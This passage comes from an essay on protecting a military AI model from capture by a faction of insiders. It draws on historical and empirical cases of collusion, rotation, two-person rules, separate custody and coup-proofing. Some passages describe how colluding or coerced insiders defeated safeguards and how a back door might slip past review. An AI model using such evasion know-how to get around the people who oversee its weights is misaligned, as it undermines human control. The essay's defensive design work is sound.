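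For a military model, an outside office should do the equivalent check by listing every model file, set of instructions and permission in service, and matching each one to a lottery record and two approvals. Starting from the engineers' list of submissions would not work, because anyone who kept a change out of the lottery could leave it off that list too. It would be even better if the military network blocked any file without a matching record from loading.

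An outside operator can also be corrupt, so it helps if other people can watch the draw. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) describes how Brazil has used its national lottery's machinery to choose which towns get a federal audit. The machinery chose towns rather than auditors, but it could also choose reviewers. A secret programme could seal a numbered list of reviewers, draw the numbers in public, and later open the list in front of an inspector to confirm that nobody had reordered it.

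### Loan officers who expect a successor

The best evidence on rotation comes from banks. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied a multinational bank in Argentina whose policy was to move loan officers to new borrowers after about three years. The officers rated each borrower's risk every month. The researchers compared these ratings with other banks' ratings of the same firms and with later defaults.

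Over the first two years of a relationship, officers' ratings became more optimistic and less informative. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 on the bank's five-point scale were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, the safest category, after allowing for other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when rotation was close, the difference in default rates between the two groups was 28 percentage points. Ratings improved even when the officer kept the borrower, so expecting a successor was enough to improve them. The published version, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), reached the same conclusion.

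The officers were protecting their careers. Those who downgraded a borrower in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. The damage to an officer's career was two to four times as large if a successor exposed the bad news instead. New officers who reported bad news in the first six months suffered no harm, so they had little reason to hide it.

These figures give a rough idea of when an officer should own up. If being exposed by a successor is twice as bad for an officer as owning up, an officer who cares only about the average outcome should own up when the chance of exposure is above 50%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 25%. A reviewer who realizes that an earlier approval was a mistake faces a similar choice. But the chance that a successor finds a well-hidden back door may be far below 25%, and the reviewer would then be better off saying nothing.

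### When the successor cannot check

Rotation had the opposite effect at a state-owned bank in India. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri studied one-year crop loans to farmers who kept no accounts and paid no tax in *Costs of Job Rotation* (2020). Loan officers there also moved after about three years, but they relied on personal judgement that a successor could hardly check. If a loan went bad after a handover, the bank could not tell whether the old officer had chosen the borrower carelessly or the new one had failed to follow up.

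Loans that officers made in the last six months of their expected time in the job were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. Loans did worse even when the officer expected to leave before the loan came due but stayed on, so the problem was apparently not just newcomers learning the job. This suggests that officers had stopped choosing borrowers carefully.

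The same officers were more careful about things their successors could check. As they neared the end of their postings, they became less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted on a previous loan, which the bank's records already showed. This helps reconcile the two studies. In Argentina, a successor could check loan documents and regular interest payments, while in India there was usually no sign of trouble until the whole loan came due.

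Rotation may or may not work well for model reviews. A successor can easily check whether a reviewer ran the required tests, provided the logs survive. It is much harder to check a judgement that a new source of training data looked trustworthy, and the consequences of a wrong judgement might not appear for years. Rotation should therefore work better if reviewers keep their test results, the exact version of the data and their reasons for approving it.

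Bhowal and colleagues found that loans made by officers who were rotated unexpectedly early did better than those made by officers who served a full term, though they called this evidence suggestive at best. A ministry could make rotation unpredictable by giving each reviewer a one-in-36 chance of moving each month. Reviewers would still stay three years on average, but nobody could tell when a reviewer's last six months had begun.

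However, the Argentine officers became more honest because they knew a handover was coming. With random dates, the chance of a move in the next six months is always about 16%, which may be too low to make reviewers admit problems. Unannounced re-checks of old approvals could add some pressure to be honest without letting careless or corrupt reviewers know when they can stop making an effort.

### Fresh scrutiny or broken ties

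Results may improve after rotation because a new reviewer looks more carefully or notices something that a tired predecessor had stopped seeing, so better results do not prove that rotation broke up any collusion. A benefit from fresh attention will probably fade as the newcomer settles in. If the problem is a corrupt arrangement, assigning reviews by lottery may end it without moving anyone to a new job.

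Company audits provide some evidence that rotation brings fresh scrutiny. US law requires the lead partner on a company's audit to change periodically, though the company may keep the same audit firm. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) reviews the evidence on mandatory rotation and describes the results as mixed. One study it cites found few benefits overall, but companies issued more corrections to their past accounts in the first two years after a new partner arrived, as one would expect if new partners found mistakes their predecessors had missed. This finding is weak evidence about collusion, especially because the audit firm keeps its business relationship with the client when the partner changes.

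The Madagascar results are harder to explain by fresh scrutiny, because the excess pairings and favours disappeared from declarations that went through the outside lottery even though it did not replace the whole inspection staff. Chalendard and colleagues also checked whether inspectors were quicker and more trusting with brokers they knew well, but the number of past dealings between them explained very little of the special treatment. Inspectors who had worked longer at the port took part more, which suggests that such arrangements take time to build and supports the case for rotation.

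In Italy, the improvements Vannutelli found seem to have come both from breaking local ties and from changing who did the auditing. They appeared as soon as the new auditor arrived and stayed roughly constant for three years, whereas the effect of fresh scrutiny should have faded. They came mainly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away, which also suggests that local ties had been the problem. In small towns, however, the gains came largely from auditors who were new to municipal work, so bringing in different people also helped.

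None of these studies involved people committed to a political cause, and rotation can help a faction of such people. If the ministry draws one standing pair from the earlier pool of 60 and keeps it for three years, the chance that the pair is captured is 3.7%. If it draws a new standing pair every month, the chance that at least one of the 36 pairs is captured is about 75%. A patient faction could wait for a month with a captured pair and submit its change then.

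Drawing a new pair of reviewers for each change is safer than keeping a permanent pair. A corrupt permanent pair could approve anything for three years, and outsiders would have plenty of time to corrupt an honest one. Drawing the pair only after the engineer has submitted the change, and can no longer withdraw it unnoticed, means that a faction cannot wait for a friendly pair before submitting. Refusals also still count against the faction if it tries again.

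### Lost expertise and poor handovers

Reviewers who stay with one subject learn more about it, and rotation loses some of that knowledge. *Outsider Oversight* cites research on food safety inspections in which frequent contact with the same businesses could improve inspectors' expertise but could also make social pressure and bribery more likely. A more recent summary of the Italian study points to a similar trade-off. Vannutelli found that the lottery helped most where mayors had been most likely to control their auditors, and that it helped more when the new auditors had more expertise.

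None of these studies measured how many faults a newly rotated pair misses. As an example, the table gives the average share of faults that both reviewers would miss if an experienced reviewer misses 10% of faults, a newcomer misses 20% for the first six months, and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Time in post | Reviewers move at different times | Both move together |
|---|---|---|
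| Three years | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| One year | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Moving reviewers every year instead of every three years would let through about 50% more faults, or more if both reviewers in a pair moved at the same time. A ministry should therefore stagger the moves so that a newcomer always works with someone experienced. The experienced reviewer can then influence the newcomer, which is another reason for the two to record their verdicts separately.

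Handovers can also distort the record of past decisions. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models what happens when the managers who assess staff warnings keep changing. A new manager inherits a file that marks earlier warnings as unsubstantiated but doesn't show whether anyone investigated them. Each such entry makes the next warning look less credible. The paper is a theoretical model rather than a study of real cases, but the same thing could plausibly happen in a review office.

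Suppose half of all warnings are properly investigated, which confirms the true ones, and every other warning is recorded as unsubstantiated. If 80% of a reliable source's warnings are true and 20% of an unreliable source's are, then 60% of the reliable source's warnings will be recorded as unsubstantiated, compared with 90% of the unreliable source's. A manager who initially thinks a source is 50% likely to be reliable would lower that estimate to 23% after seeing three unsubstantiated warnings, even if nobody had investigated any of them.

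A faction could exploit rotation by having its members dismiss an honest engineer's warnings before their turn as reviewers ends. Their successors would then ignore the engineer in good faith. To prevent this, the review file should state who investigated each warning, what they tested and what they left untested. The new reviewer should also be able to speak to the engineer directly.

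## Case histories: colluding pairs and separate custodians

The auditors, inspectors and loan officers in those field studies mostly protected money, and their employers could usually recover from a bad decision. Bodyguards, vault keepers and nuclear custodians are more like the reviewers of a military model, because a single bad act may be impossible to undo.

The known cases overrepresent failures. Historians and prosecutors study the vaults that thieves emptied, while conspirators who gave up because they couldn't win over a second key-holder leave little trace. The cases can therefore show how a safeguard fails, but not how often it fails or how many plots it deterred. For nuclear custody, by contrast, there is no public record of a faction firing a weapon under any system, so the absence of failures is little evidence of which system deserves the credit.

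### Two guards at one gate

On October 31, 1984, the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, was walking from her house to her office next door. Two of her police guards, Beant Singh and Satwant Singh, were on duty at a gate along the path. Beant fired five rounds at her from a revolver and Satwant fired 25 from a carbine. Both men were Sikhs, angry about an army assault that June on militants in the Golden Temple at Amritsar.

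Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter. According to Bunn and Sagan, Gandhi refused because she could not claim to be secular while removing people of one community from her own house. Beant was a long-standing guard and her favourite, while Satwant was new.

Accounts differ on how the two came to be on duty together. In *Insider Threats*, a 2017 panel discussion by the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation, Sagan said that they conspired to join the same detail and shot Gandhi when they were alone with her. He also said they were cousins. The written guide says only that they conspired.

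The court record supports most of Sagan's version. The official summary of the Indian Supreme Court's judgment, *Kehar Singh & Ors vs State (Delhi Admn.)* (Oza, 1988), describes how each man got to the gate. Beant swapped shifts with another sub-inspector. Satwant, who should have been at a different post, said he had dysentery and got the sentry booth by the gate because it was near a latrine. One judge found that Satwant had manipulated his posting. Beant never stood trial because he died of gunshot wounds soon after his arrest. But Gandhi was not alone with the two men. A head constable was holding an umbrella over her, two members of her staff were close behind, and a bullet wounded another police officer.

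The guards used a shift swap and a stomach complaint to get around the roster, and they could have got around a lottery the same way. If a supervisor draws two guards for a gate from a pool of 20 each day, any particular pair will be drawn about one day in 190. But if guards can trade places after the draw, two colluding guards need only wait until one of them is drawn, and then the other can swap in. Swaps and sick leave should therefore trigger a new draw, as should the sudden absence of someone reviewing an AI model.

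Better pairing might not have saved Gandhi, though. Either guard could have killed her without the other's consent, so their pairing was not a strict two-person rule. An honest guard beside Beant could only have reacted after the first shots, as the head constable did.

### Key-holders under threat

In 2004, robbers in Belfast knew in advance which two Northern Bank officials had the vault keys they needed, and they took both men's families hostage. On the night of December 19, one group drove Chris Ward to the home of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan, which another group had entered by posing as police. Both men went to work the next day as instructed. After the other staff left at six, Ward and McMullan let the robbers in, and the gang removed £26.5 million over about two hours.

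Prosecutors later charged Ward with taking part willingly and alleged that the kidnapping of his family was a sham. He denied it, and the court acquitted him in 2008. Bunn and Sagan treat the robbery as a conspiracy of two coerced insiders. Someone watching the vault could not have told whether the two men were acting willingly. A ministry that automatically punished both reviewers after a bad approval could therefore punish victims of coercion, and reviewers who expected that would have less reason to report a threat afterwards.

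In another British robbery, six men entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport in 1983 and poured flammable liquid over the two guards who had the keys and combinations to the vault. As Pedersen recounts, another employee, who pretended to be a victim, had told the gang which two guards to threaten. The vault required two people to open it, but this gave little protection once the robbers could threaten both in the same room.

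A last-minute draw could make coercion much less likely to succeed. Suppose a bank has ten possible key-holders and draws two each morning. A gang that takes two of their families hostage the night before has a one in 45 chance of having picked the right pair. With four families, the chance is only about 13%. But the bank now has to vet ten people, any of whom could be the next informer.

Software offers a defence that a vault doesn't. A ministry could hold an approved change for two days and require both reviewers to confirm it again from a secure building, where each could speak privately to a security officer. A gang would then have to hold the reviewers' families for days without anyone noticing. The delay would be tolerable for a routine update, but not for an urgent security fix.

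### Missile officers who shared test answers

In January 2014, the US Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on monthly tests on launch procedures. Investigators looking into illegal drugs had found that officers were texting each other answers. By the end of the month, the Air Force had implicated 92 of the base's roughly 190 missile officers. Some had cheated, and others had known about it and said nothing.

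These officers worked under one of the strictest two-person rules. Two of them serve together in each underground launch centre, and both have to act to send a launch command. A launch normally also requires a command from a second centre. The cheating did not breach this rule, but the rule relies on officers to report a partner's misconduct, and nearly half of this carefully screened group had either joined in misconduct or kept quiet about it.

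The officers had no political cause and took no bribes. The pass mark was 90%, but they believed their commanders expected perfect scores and would hold anything less against them in promotions. Helping a colleague probably seemed kind and fairly harmless. The same officers might have behaved very differently if a partner had proposed an unauthorized launch, so the scandal is better evidence about everyday shortcuts than about treason.

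Loyalty this widespread is hard to counter with random pairing. Two officers drawn at random from the base would both have been among the 92 about 23% of the time. Partners from another base might have helped, since the Air Force found no similar cheating at its other two missile bases. However, former officers said the practice went back decades and was not confined to Malmstrom.

The Air Force removed nine commanders and changed the test to pass or fail, which reduced the pressure to cheat. A ministry could easily create similar pressure by ranking reviewers on how quickly they clear their queues. Reviewers struggling to meet the same target have good reason to sign for each other without reading the change.

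### One insider crime in ten

Bunn and Sagan cite a 1990 RAND database in which conspiracies accounted for about 10% of insider crimes. Security specialists seem to find such conspiracies hard to believe. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most countries with weapons-usable material, a majority called a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together.

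The 10% figure may understate the importance of collusion for an asset under a two-person rule, because a thief who can act alone doesn't need an accomplice. Suppose a set of facilities suffers 100 insider crimes, 90 by individuals and 10 by groups, and then adopts a two-person rule that stops nine-tenths of the individuals and none of the groups. Groups would commit 10 of the 19 remaining crimes, so collusion would be the main problem even though the rule had worked very well.

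The database also includes only crimes that somebody discovered. Groups may be easier to catch because any member can talk, or harder because members can cover for each other, so the true share could be higher or lower.

Bunn and Sagan advise designing nuclear security to give substantial protection against even a small group of insiders, and having "red teams" work out how such a group might steal material. One of their examples is a 1998 plot to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb, from one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities. The public knows about the plot because Russia's security service wanted credit for stopping it. Other services may have foiled similar plots without disclosing them.

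### Separate custody of nuclear weapons

Several governments have tried to make collusion harder by giving nuclear warheads to one organization and the means of firing them to another. The arrangements differed most in the level at which the two chains of command met.

| Arrangement | Controlled the warheads | Would have fired them | First common superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, from 1947 | Civilian Atomic Energy Commission | Armed forces | President |
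| Thor missiles in Britain, 1959–1963 | US Air Force officers | Royal Air Force crews | None |
| France, since 1964 | Special gendarmerie unit, alongside the forces | Air force and navy | President |
| Soviet Union, from the late 1950s | A directorate of the defence ministry | Missile, air and naval forces | Defence minister |

**United States.** The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the country's atomic bombs to a new civilian commission, which could transfer them to the armed forces only on the president's orders. The nuclear core of an early bomb was a separate part that a crew inserted before use, so civilians could keep the cores while the military held the casings. In 1948 defence officials asked for custody, arguing that divided control would cause delays in a war and that troops needed to know the weapons they would use. President Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing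 lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb.

Civilian custody eroded, although nobody had shown that it had failed. In 1950 Truman let the military store bomb casings without cores overseas, and in 1951, during the Korean War, he transferred nine complete bombs to the Air Force. President Eisenhower moved many more to the armed forces so that they could respond quickly to a surprise attack. In the later 1950s, new designs sealed the core permanently inside the weapon, which left no separate part for civilians to keep. President Johnson ended what remained of civilian custody in 1967.

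By then, the government had begun to fit some weapons with coded locks, so that troops could hold them but not arm them without a code from higher up. Digital signatures could similarly enforce the earlier proposal to block unapproved model files. The army would keep the weights on its own machines, which would load only files that a separate office had signed. Separating control this way would be much cheaper than having civilians guard every copy, but anyone who obtained the office's signing key could approve any file.

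**Thor missiles.** Between 1959 and 1963, the Royal Air Force operated 60 American-built Thor missiles at 20 sites in eastern England. Britain owned the missiles, and the United States owned the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The two countries' agreement required both governments to approve a launch. This is the only one of the four arrangements in which no official could give orders to both key-holders.

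The arrangement needed an American officer on duty at every site, day and night. Each post takes about five people once leave and training are included, so 20 sites would need roughly 100 officers just to hold the second key. Those officers were also badly outnumbered. A British faction that controlled a site could have tried to take the American's key by force, with little to deter it except the certainty of a crisis with the United States. A lone outside reviewer working in an army office could face a milder form of the same pressure, which is a good reason to let such reviewers work from their own organization's building.

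**France.** The air force and navy operate France's nuclear weapons, but a special unit of the gendarmerie, a military police force, has helped control them since 1964. The gendarmes guard the weapons and check that nobody moves or tampers with them without government authority. They report to the defence minister rather than to the commanders who would carry out a strike.

France had recently faced a rebellious faction in its own military when it set up the unit. In April 1961, generals in Algiers rebelled against President de Gaulle while scientists were preparing a nuclear test elsewhere in French Algeria. The test went ahead during the revolt, and historians still disagree about whether the government hurried it to keep the device away from the rebels. The unit requires a permanent body of specialists who partly duplicate the forces' own security. Since France reveals little about how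 the unit works, outsiders cannot tell whether the gendarmes could stop a determined commander or would only raise the alarm.

**Soviet Union.** At first, the organization that built Soviet warheads also had custody of them. In the late 1950s, custody passed to a directorate that answered to the defence minister and was separate from the missile, air and naval forces. It often stored warheads well away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Western analysts long believed that the KGB, the security service, also helped guard the warheads, though accounts of its role differ.

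Storing warheads separately from missiles reduced readiness. When the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, it kept the warheads for its medium-range missiles in a depot near Havana, more than 200 kilometres by road from some of the launch sites. The distance would have delayed an authorized launch as much as one by a rogue commander. Later in the 1960s, the Soviet Union began to keep long-range missiles on alert with their warheads attached, so separate storage no longer protected those missiles.

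Soviet history also shows that separation can fail when the heads of the separate organizations collude. In August 1991, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and the interior minister all joined the attempt to overthrow President Gorbachev. Even if a rule had required approval from all three organizations, a plotter would have headed each one. The coup still collapsed within days, partly because lower-ranking officers refused to cooperate. Requiring approval from separate organizations is therefore safer if the approvers can refuse their own chiefs without losing their jobs.

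### Commissars who countersigned orders

In 1918, the Bolsheviks needed thousands of former tsarist officers to fight a civil war but did not trust them. The Red Army therefore attached a political commissar to each commander and required both to sign everyday orders. The two reported through separate hierarchies, one military and one political.

The commissar's veto was formally narrow. Under rules that Leon Trotsky issued in April 1918, a commissar's signature on an operational order meant only that the order had no counter-revolutionary motive. A commissar who thought an order militarily unwise could complain to higher authority but could not delay it. This distinction was sensible but hard to apply, because an incompetent order and a treacherous one can look the same. Commissars who expected to be blamed for signing a traitor's order also had strong reason to question doubtful ones.

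Soviet leaders kept changing their minds about whether the second signature was worth having. They began to phase it out in the mid-1920s and restored it in 1937, during Stalin's purge of the officer corps. They dropped it in 1940, after a costly war with Finland, and brought it back in July 1941, weeks after the German invasion. In October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, they abolished it for good.

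The official explanation for ending dual command in 1942 was that commanders had proved their loyalty and gained experience, and that the arrangement now hindered them in leading troops. Two people with authority over one battle can delay each other, and neither is clearly to blame for a defeat. Political officers stayed on as the commanders' deputies without a veto, and the secret police kept its own network of informers in the army. Stalin had decided that he could keep watching his officers without requiring a second signature on every order.

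No one can say how much the commissars contributed to the army's loyalty. No Soviet commander seized power in those years, but terror, propaganda and a war for survival could each explain that. Delay is less of a problem in model review, because most changes to a model can wait a day, while a division under attack may have only minutes to decide. The commissars' history is most relevant to emergency changes, where the second check may have to come after the decision.

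### Nine keys and one company

Formally separate organizations may not be separate in practice. In March 2022, thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $600 million from Ronin, a network that players of the online game Axie Infinity used to move money in and out of the game. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation attributed the theft to North Korean hackers. Nine "validators" each held a key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them.

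Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organization of the game's community. According to Sky Mavis, the DAO allowed the company to sign on its behalf in November 2021 to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody revoked the permission, so attackers who broke into Sky Mavis's systems had access to five signatures. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried to withdraw funds and couldn't.

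Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any one organization, independently of the others. If nine separate organizations each held one key, the chance of getting at least five keys would be about one in 1,100. With one company holding four keys and able to use a fifth, the chance rises to 10%. Revoking the DAO's permission on time would have lowered it only to about 4%, because the attacker would have needed just one more key from the other five holders.

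Sky Mavis responded by raising the requirement to eight signatures out of nine. This makes theft much harder, but any two validators can stop every withdrawal by going offline or refusing to sign.

The internet's domain name system offers a better model. Pedersen describes how ICANN, the body that coordinates it, split a recovery key among trusted volunteers whom it deliberately chose from around the world. At least five of them must combine their shares to recover it. A ministry should likewise count the organizations that could produce enough approvals, rather than the keys. If the army and an intelligence agency both let one contractor run their approval software, the contractor may be able to produce both signatures. Temporary permissions should also expire automatically, since the people who grant them in a rush may forget to remove them.

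### A cashier and a state official

The people who guard a casino's money each have a different employer or superior. For *Preventing Insider Theft*, Bunn and Glynn (2013) interviewed security managers at several US casinos and drug companies. A cashier and a security employee must both agree before anyone enters a casino's cash vault. When staff move cash or chips, the deliverer and the recipient both sign for the amount. A gaming commission member, whom the casino can neither promote nor dismiss, often watches the cash count.

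The casinos also addressed the problem of a common superior by having the staff who watch the security cameras report through a separate chain of command rather than to the general manager, in case the manager has something to hide. The drug companies similarly kept each site's manager out of the security chain.

These measures have not ended collusion. Bunn and Glynn describe a cocktail waitress who worked with a dealer to steal chips. *When the Chips Are Down* (2009), an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that three slot-machine technicians at a Las Vegas casino generated false jackpots and stole an estimated $1 million or more. The technicians did the same job and presumably understood the same weakness in the machines, which would have made it easier to plan the theft together. In a California case, investigators believed that a cash-cage supervisor had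 helped an employee embezzle over $400,000.

Casino managers told Bunn and Glynn that a cashier could probably skim a few hundred dollars a day unnoticed, and that small losses weren't worth the cost of prevention. Bunn and Glynn thought constant suspicion was unlikely to inspire loyalty and likely to make ordinary staff less willing to report problems, although several managers said that anonymous tip lines were among their most productive security measures. The interviews are good evidence of how casinos divide responsibility, but they were few and anonymous, and the managers were describing their own systems. They also don't measure how much theft this division prevents.

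### An extra person in the cockpit

In March 2015, Germanwings co-pilot Andreas Lubitz waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors against hijackers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which also let Lubitz keep the captain out. US airlines already had another crew member enter the cockpit when a pilot left. Within days of the crash, Canada ordered its airlines to do the same, and European regulators recommended it.

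European pilots objected, and their association argued that the rule brought new risks because the extra person might not know how to fly and might have passed less stringent background checks than a pilot. In a survey by the European regulator, many pilots said the rule created more risk than it removed. Pilots made up 86% of respondents and may have disliked being watched, but their objection matches Sagan's argument that a new guard is also a new potential threat. In late 2016, the regulator proposed letting each airline decide whether to keep the rule, alongside psychological assessments of pilots. Lufthansa, Germanwings' parent company, dropped the rule in 2017.

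The rule reduces risk only if flight attendants in the cockpit prevent more crashes than they cause. If an attendant would stop half of the pilots who tried to crash, then attendants must be less than half as likely as pilots to use the opportunity to crash the plane themselves. Nobody has good figures for either risk, because both events are extremely rare. An attendant who doesn't understand the controls may still be able to help by opening the door for the other pilot.

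A second person, even a qualified one, can intervene only if they stay in the room. In Pedersen's account of the 1999 EgyptAir crash, which killed more than 200 people, a pilot ordered a younger first officer out of the cockpit, waited until he was alone, and put the aircraft into a dive. Egyptian officials disputed that the crash was deliberate. If Pedersen is right, the pilot's seniority was enough to remove one of the people who could have intervened.

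A reviewer from another agency raises the same concern as a flight attendant who sits in the cockpit while one pilot is out. The reviewer needs access to a secret model and may know less about it than the army's own engineers. A ministry can reduce the risk by letting the reviewer refuse a change but not edit or copy the model. Relying on screening instead of a second reviewer would be risky, since Lufthansa's records described Andreas Lubitz as "100 percent fit" to fly before he deliberately crashed Germanwings Flight 9525.

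## Coup data: rival forces and reshuffled officers

Coups provide better data than individual case histories. In a coup, a faction inside the state tries to seize executive power by force or the threat of it, so coups are the closest measured equivalent of factional capture. Most attempts happen in the open, so researchers can count failures as well as successes.

Powell and Thyne (2011) assembled the standard dataset on coup attempts, which starts in 1950. A later analysis of their data, *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, counts 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded. Plotters who doubt their chances tend not to act, and the data leave out plots that collapsed before anyone acted, so this success rate of about half should not be read as a typical plot's chance of success.

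Plotters seldom command enough troops to hold a capital, so they need other units to join them or stay in barracks. Each commander's choice depends heavily on what the others seem likely to do. *Training the Man on Horseback*, in War on the Rocks, quotes the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that success depends less on firepower than on "setting and coordinating expectations". Suppose a plot needs three garrisons to stand aside, and each has a 50% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the plot has a 12.5% chance of success. If a radio broadcast convinces all three that the others have already given in, success is close to certain. A reviewer who sees that a partner has already signed faces a milder form of the same pressure.

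Rulers try to prevent coups by splitting their forces under separate commands, which resembles cross-organization approval, and by moving officers around, which resembles rotation. Coup research has no close equivalent of random assignment.

### Forces outside the army's command

Political scientists call the first method counterbalancing. A ruler builds a presidential guard, militarized police force or militia to offset the regular army. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin says a counterweight must report to the regime outside the military chain of command and have access to the places plotters need to seize. A palace regiment under the army chief would fail the first condition, and a police force in a distant province would fail the second.

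De Bruin (2021) describes her dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. It records how each force was commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed, and how many potential counterweights each country had.

The main results are from De Bruin (2018), *Preventing Coups d'état*. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterweights, but those rulers did not face fewer attempts. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

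Whether a ruler gains overall depends on the size of the two effects. In an invented example, a country has a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, so the ruler has a 2% chance of being overthrown. A new guard cuts the success rate to 35% but raises the chance of an attempt to 6% in its first year. The ruler's risk that year is 2.1%, slightly worse than before. If attempts then return to their old rate, the risk falls to 1.4%. A ruler in immediate danger might therefore hesitate to create a counterweight that would be useful later.

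De Bruin also examined 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed, to find out why counterweights work. One possibility is that commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so they find it hard to plot together. The other is that members of a rival force fight a coup because they fear the new rulers might disband them. The ousted leader could use the force to stage a comeback, and any promise to spare it is hard to believe. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, this fear mattered much more in the 16 cases than difficulty in coordinating.

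The kind of force may matter too. New popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no significant effect. Some individual cases fit this pattern. Paramilitary police served the rulers of Cuba and Sierra Leone well, and Mali's president was overthrown after building a militia. Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah is an exception, since he was overthrown after building a presidential guard.

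Coup attempts may follow the creation of new forces because the army resents them, or because rulers create them when they already expect trouble. De Bruin acknowledged that her data could not show which explanation was right. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, found that dictators add counterweights after a failed coup, though the effect was moderate. This makes the second explanation more plausible, since a country that has just had one attempt is probably at higher risk of another.

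Counterweights can also make a coup bloodier. In the Dominican Republic, a coup in 1963 succeeded without bloodshed, while one in 1965 grew into a civil war. De Bruin found that coup attempts rarely lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight makes this more likely. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, similarly found that additional counterweights significantly raise a state's risk of civil conflict.

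### Conflicting results

Other studies disagree about whether rival forces prevent coup attempts, make them fail, or do neither. In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) used data from 1975 to 1999 and found nearly the reverse of De Bruin's pattern. The risk of an attempt fell as a country's forces became more evenly divided, was lowest at about two equally strong organizations, and rose with further division. They found no robust effect on whether attempts succeeded.

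*Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) attributes such conflicting findings partly to differences in how researchers measure rival forces. It also describes the mixed results of an earlier test, Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012).

| Study | What it counted | Coup attempts | Success of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell (2012) | Ground forces, weighted by size | No clear effect | No clear effect |
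| Powell (2012) | Whether paramilitary forces existed | Fewer | Lower |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Balance between rival forces | Fewer up to about two equal forces, then more | No robust effect |
| De Bruin | Forces outside military command, near the centres of power | No fewer, and more just after a new force | Lower |

The usual way to weight forces by size is the "effective number" of organizations, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the troops. Two armies of 50,000 give 1/(0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. An army of 98,000 and a palace guard of 2,000 give only 1.04, almost the same as one army, even though the guard may be the president's only protection against plotters. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, found that coups from 1950 to 2017 succeeded more often when plotters captured the leader, and that presidential guards made capture less likely, an effect that a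 count based on troop numbers would largely leave out.

Jin instead uses a combined index for 76 countries from 1965 to 2005, based on the number of security forces, civilian control of cabinet posts, purges and cuts in military spending. The index may describe a regime's overall defences better than any single count, but a ministry deciding whether to add one outside reviewer needs to know each measure's separate effect.

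The evidence that separate forces help defeat a coup under way seems somewhat stronger than the evidence that they deter one. De Bruin's measure fits the question more closely, and the results for paramilitary and presidential guards are in the same direction. Neither finding is strong enough to quantify the benefit of an outside reviewer.

### Moving officers without making enemies

Rulers who fear coups often rotate commanders to keep them from forming strong bonds with their troops (Talmadge 2016, *Different Threats, Different Militaries*). A general who arrived last month probably can't count on a division's officers the way one who has led it for ten years can.

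The most relevant statistics cover political elites more than field commanders. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) tracked the cabinets of dictatorships from 1967 to 2020, separating officials who left the leadership from those who moved to another senior job. In a median year, a dictatorship dismissed about one in seven of its top officials and reshuffled about as many. Dictators who relied on reshuffles stayed in power longer, while dismissals increased a dictator's risk of losing office.

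Both methods break up groups that might plot together. But officials who watch colleagues lose their jobs may conclude that they are next and have little to lose by acting against the regime, while those who expect another good post have a reason to keep it going. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight heads of the security police between 1994 and 2020. Seven became ministers, ambassadors, Security Council secretaries or heads of state companies, and one retired. When mass protests threatened his rule in 2020, almost nobody in the elite defected.

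Baturo and Olar controlled for failed coups, elite cohesion and several measures of a leader's strength, but they acknowledged that observational data cannot prove causation. A dictator who is already secure can more safely keep potential rivals around. Their main outcome was how long dictators survived, which depends on much besides coups. So the study gives little direct evidence on whether reshuffles provoke plots, though it suggests that dismissals are more dangerous.

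Purges can also protect a ruler by removing people who might lead a coup and, as Jin points out, by warning others that the ruler can identify plotters. But officers who see a purge coming have a reason to strike first. A careful ruler would wait until they were too weak to do so. Purges would then look safer in the data than they would be for a ruler who tried one at a bad moment.

A ministry should therefore rotate reviewers into jobs of similar pay and standing, so that a move does not look like a punishment. It also needs to limit who can order a move, because an official who can reassign reviewers can get rid of anyone who refuses to approve a change to a model and call it routine rotation. An office outside that official's control should set the schedule.

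### The cost in fighting power

The measures rulers take to prevent coups weaken their armies. Talmadge compared how militaries organize themselves when the main perceived threat is a foreign enemy and when it is a coup by their own officers.

| | Organized for war | Organized against coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Merit decides, and poor performers lose command | Loyalty and family ties decide, and proven skill can harm a career |
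| Training | Frequent and realistic, in small and large units | Restricted, especially near the capital |
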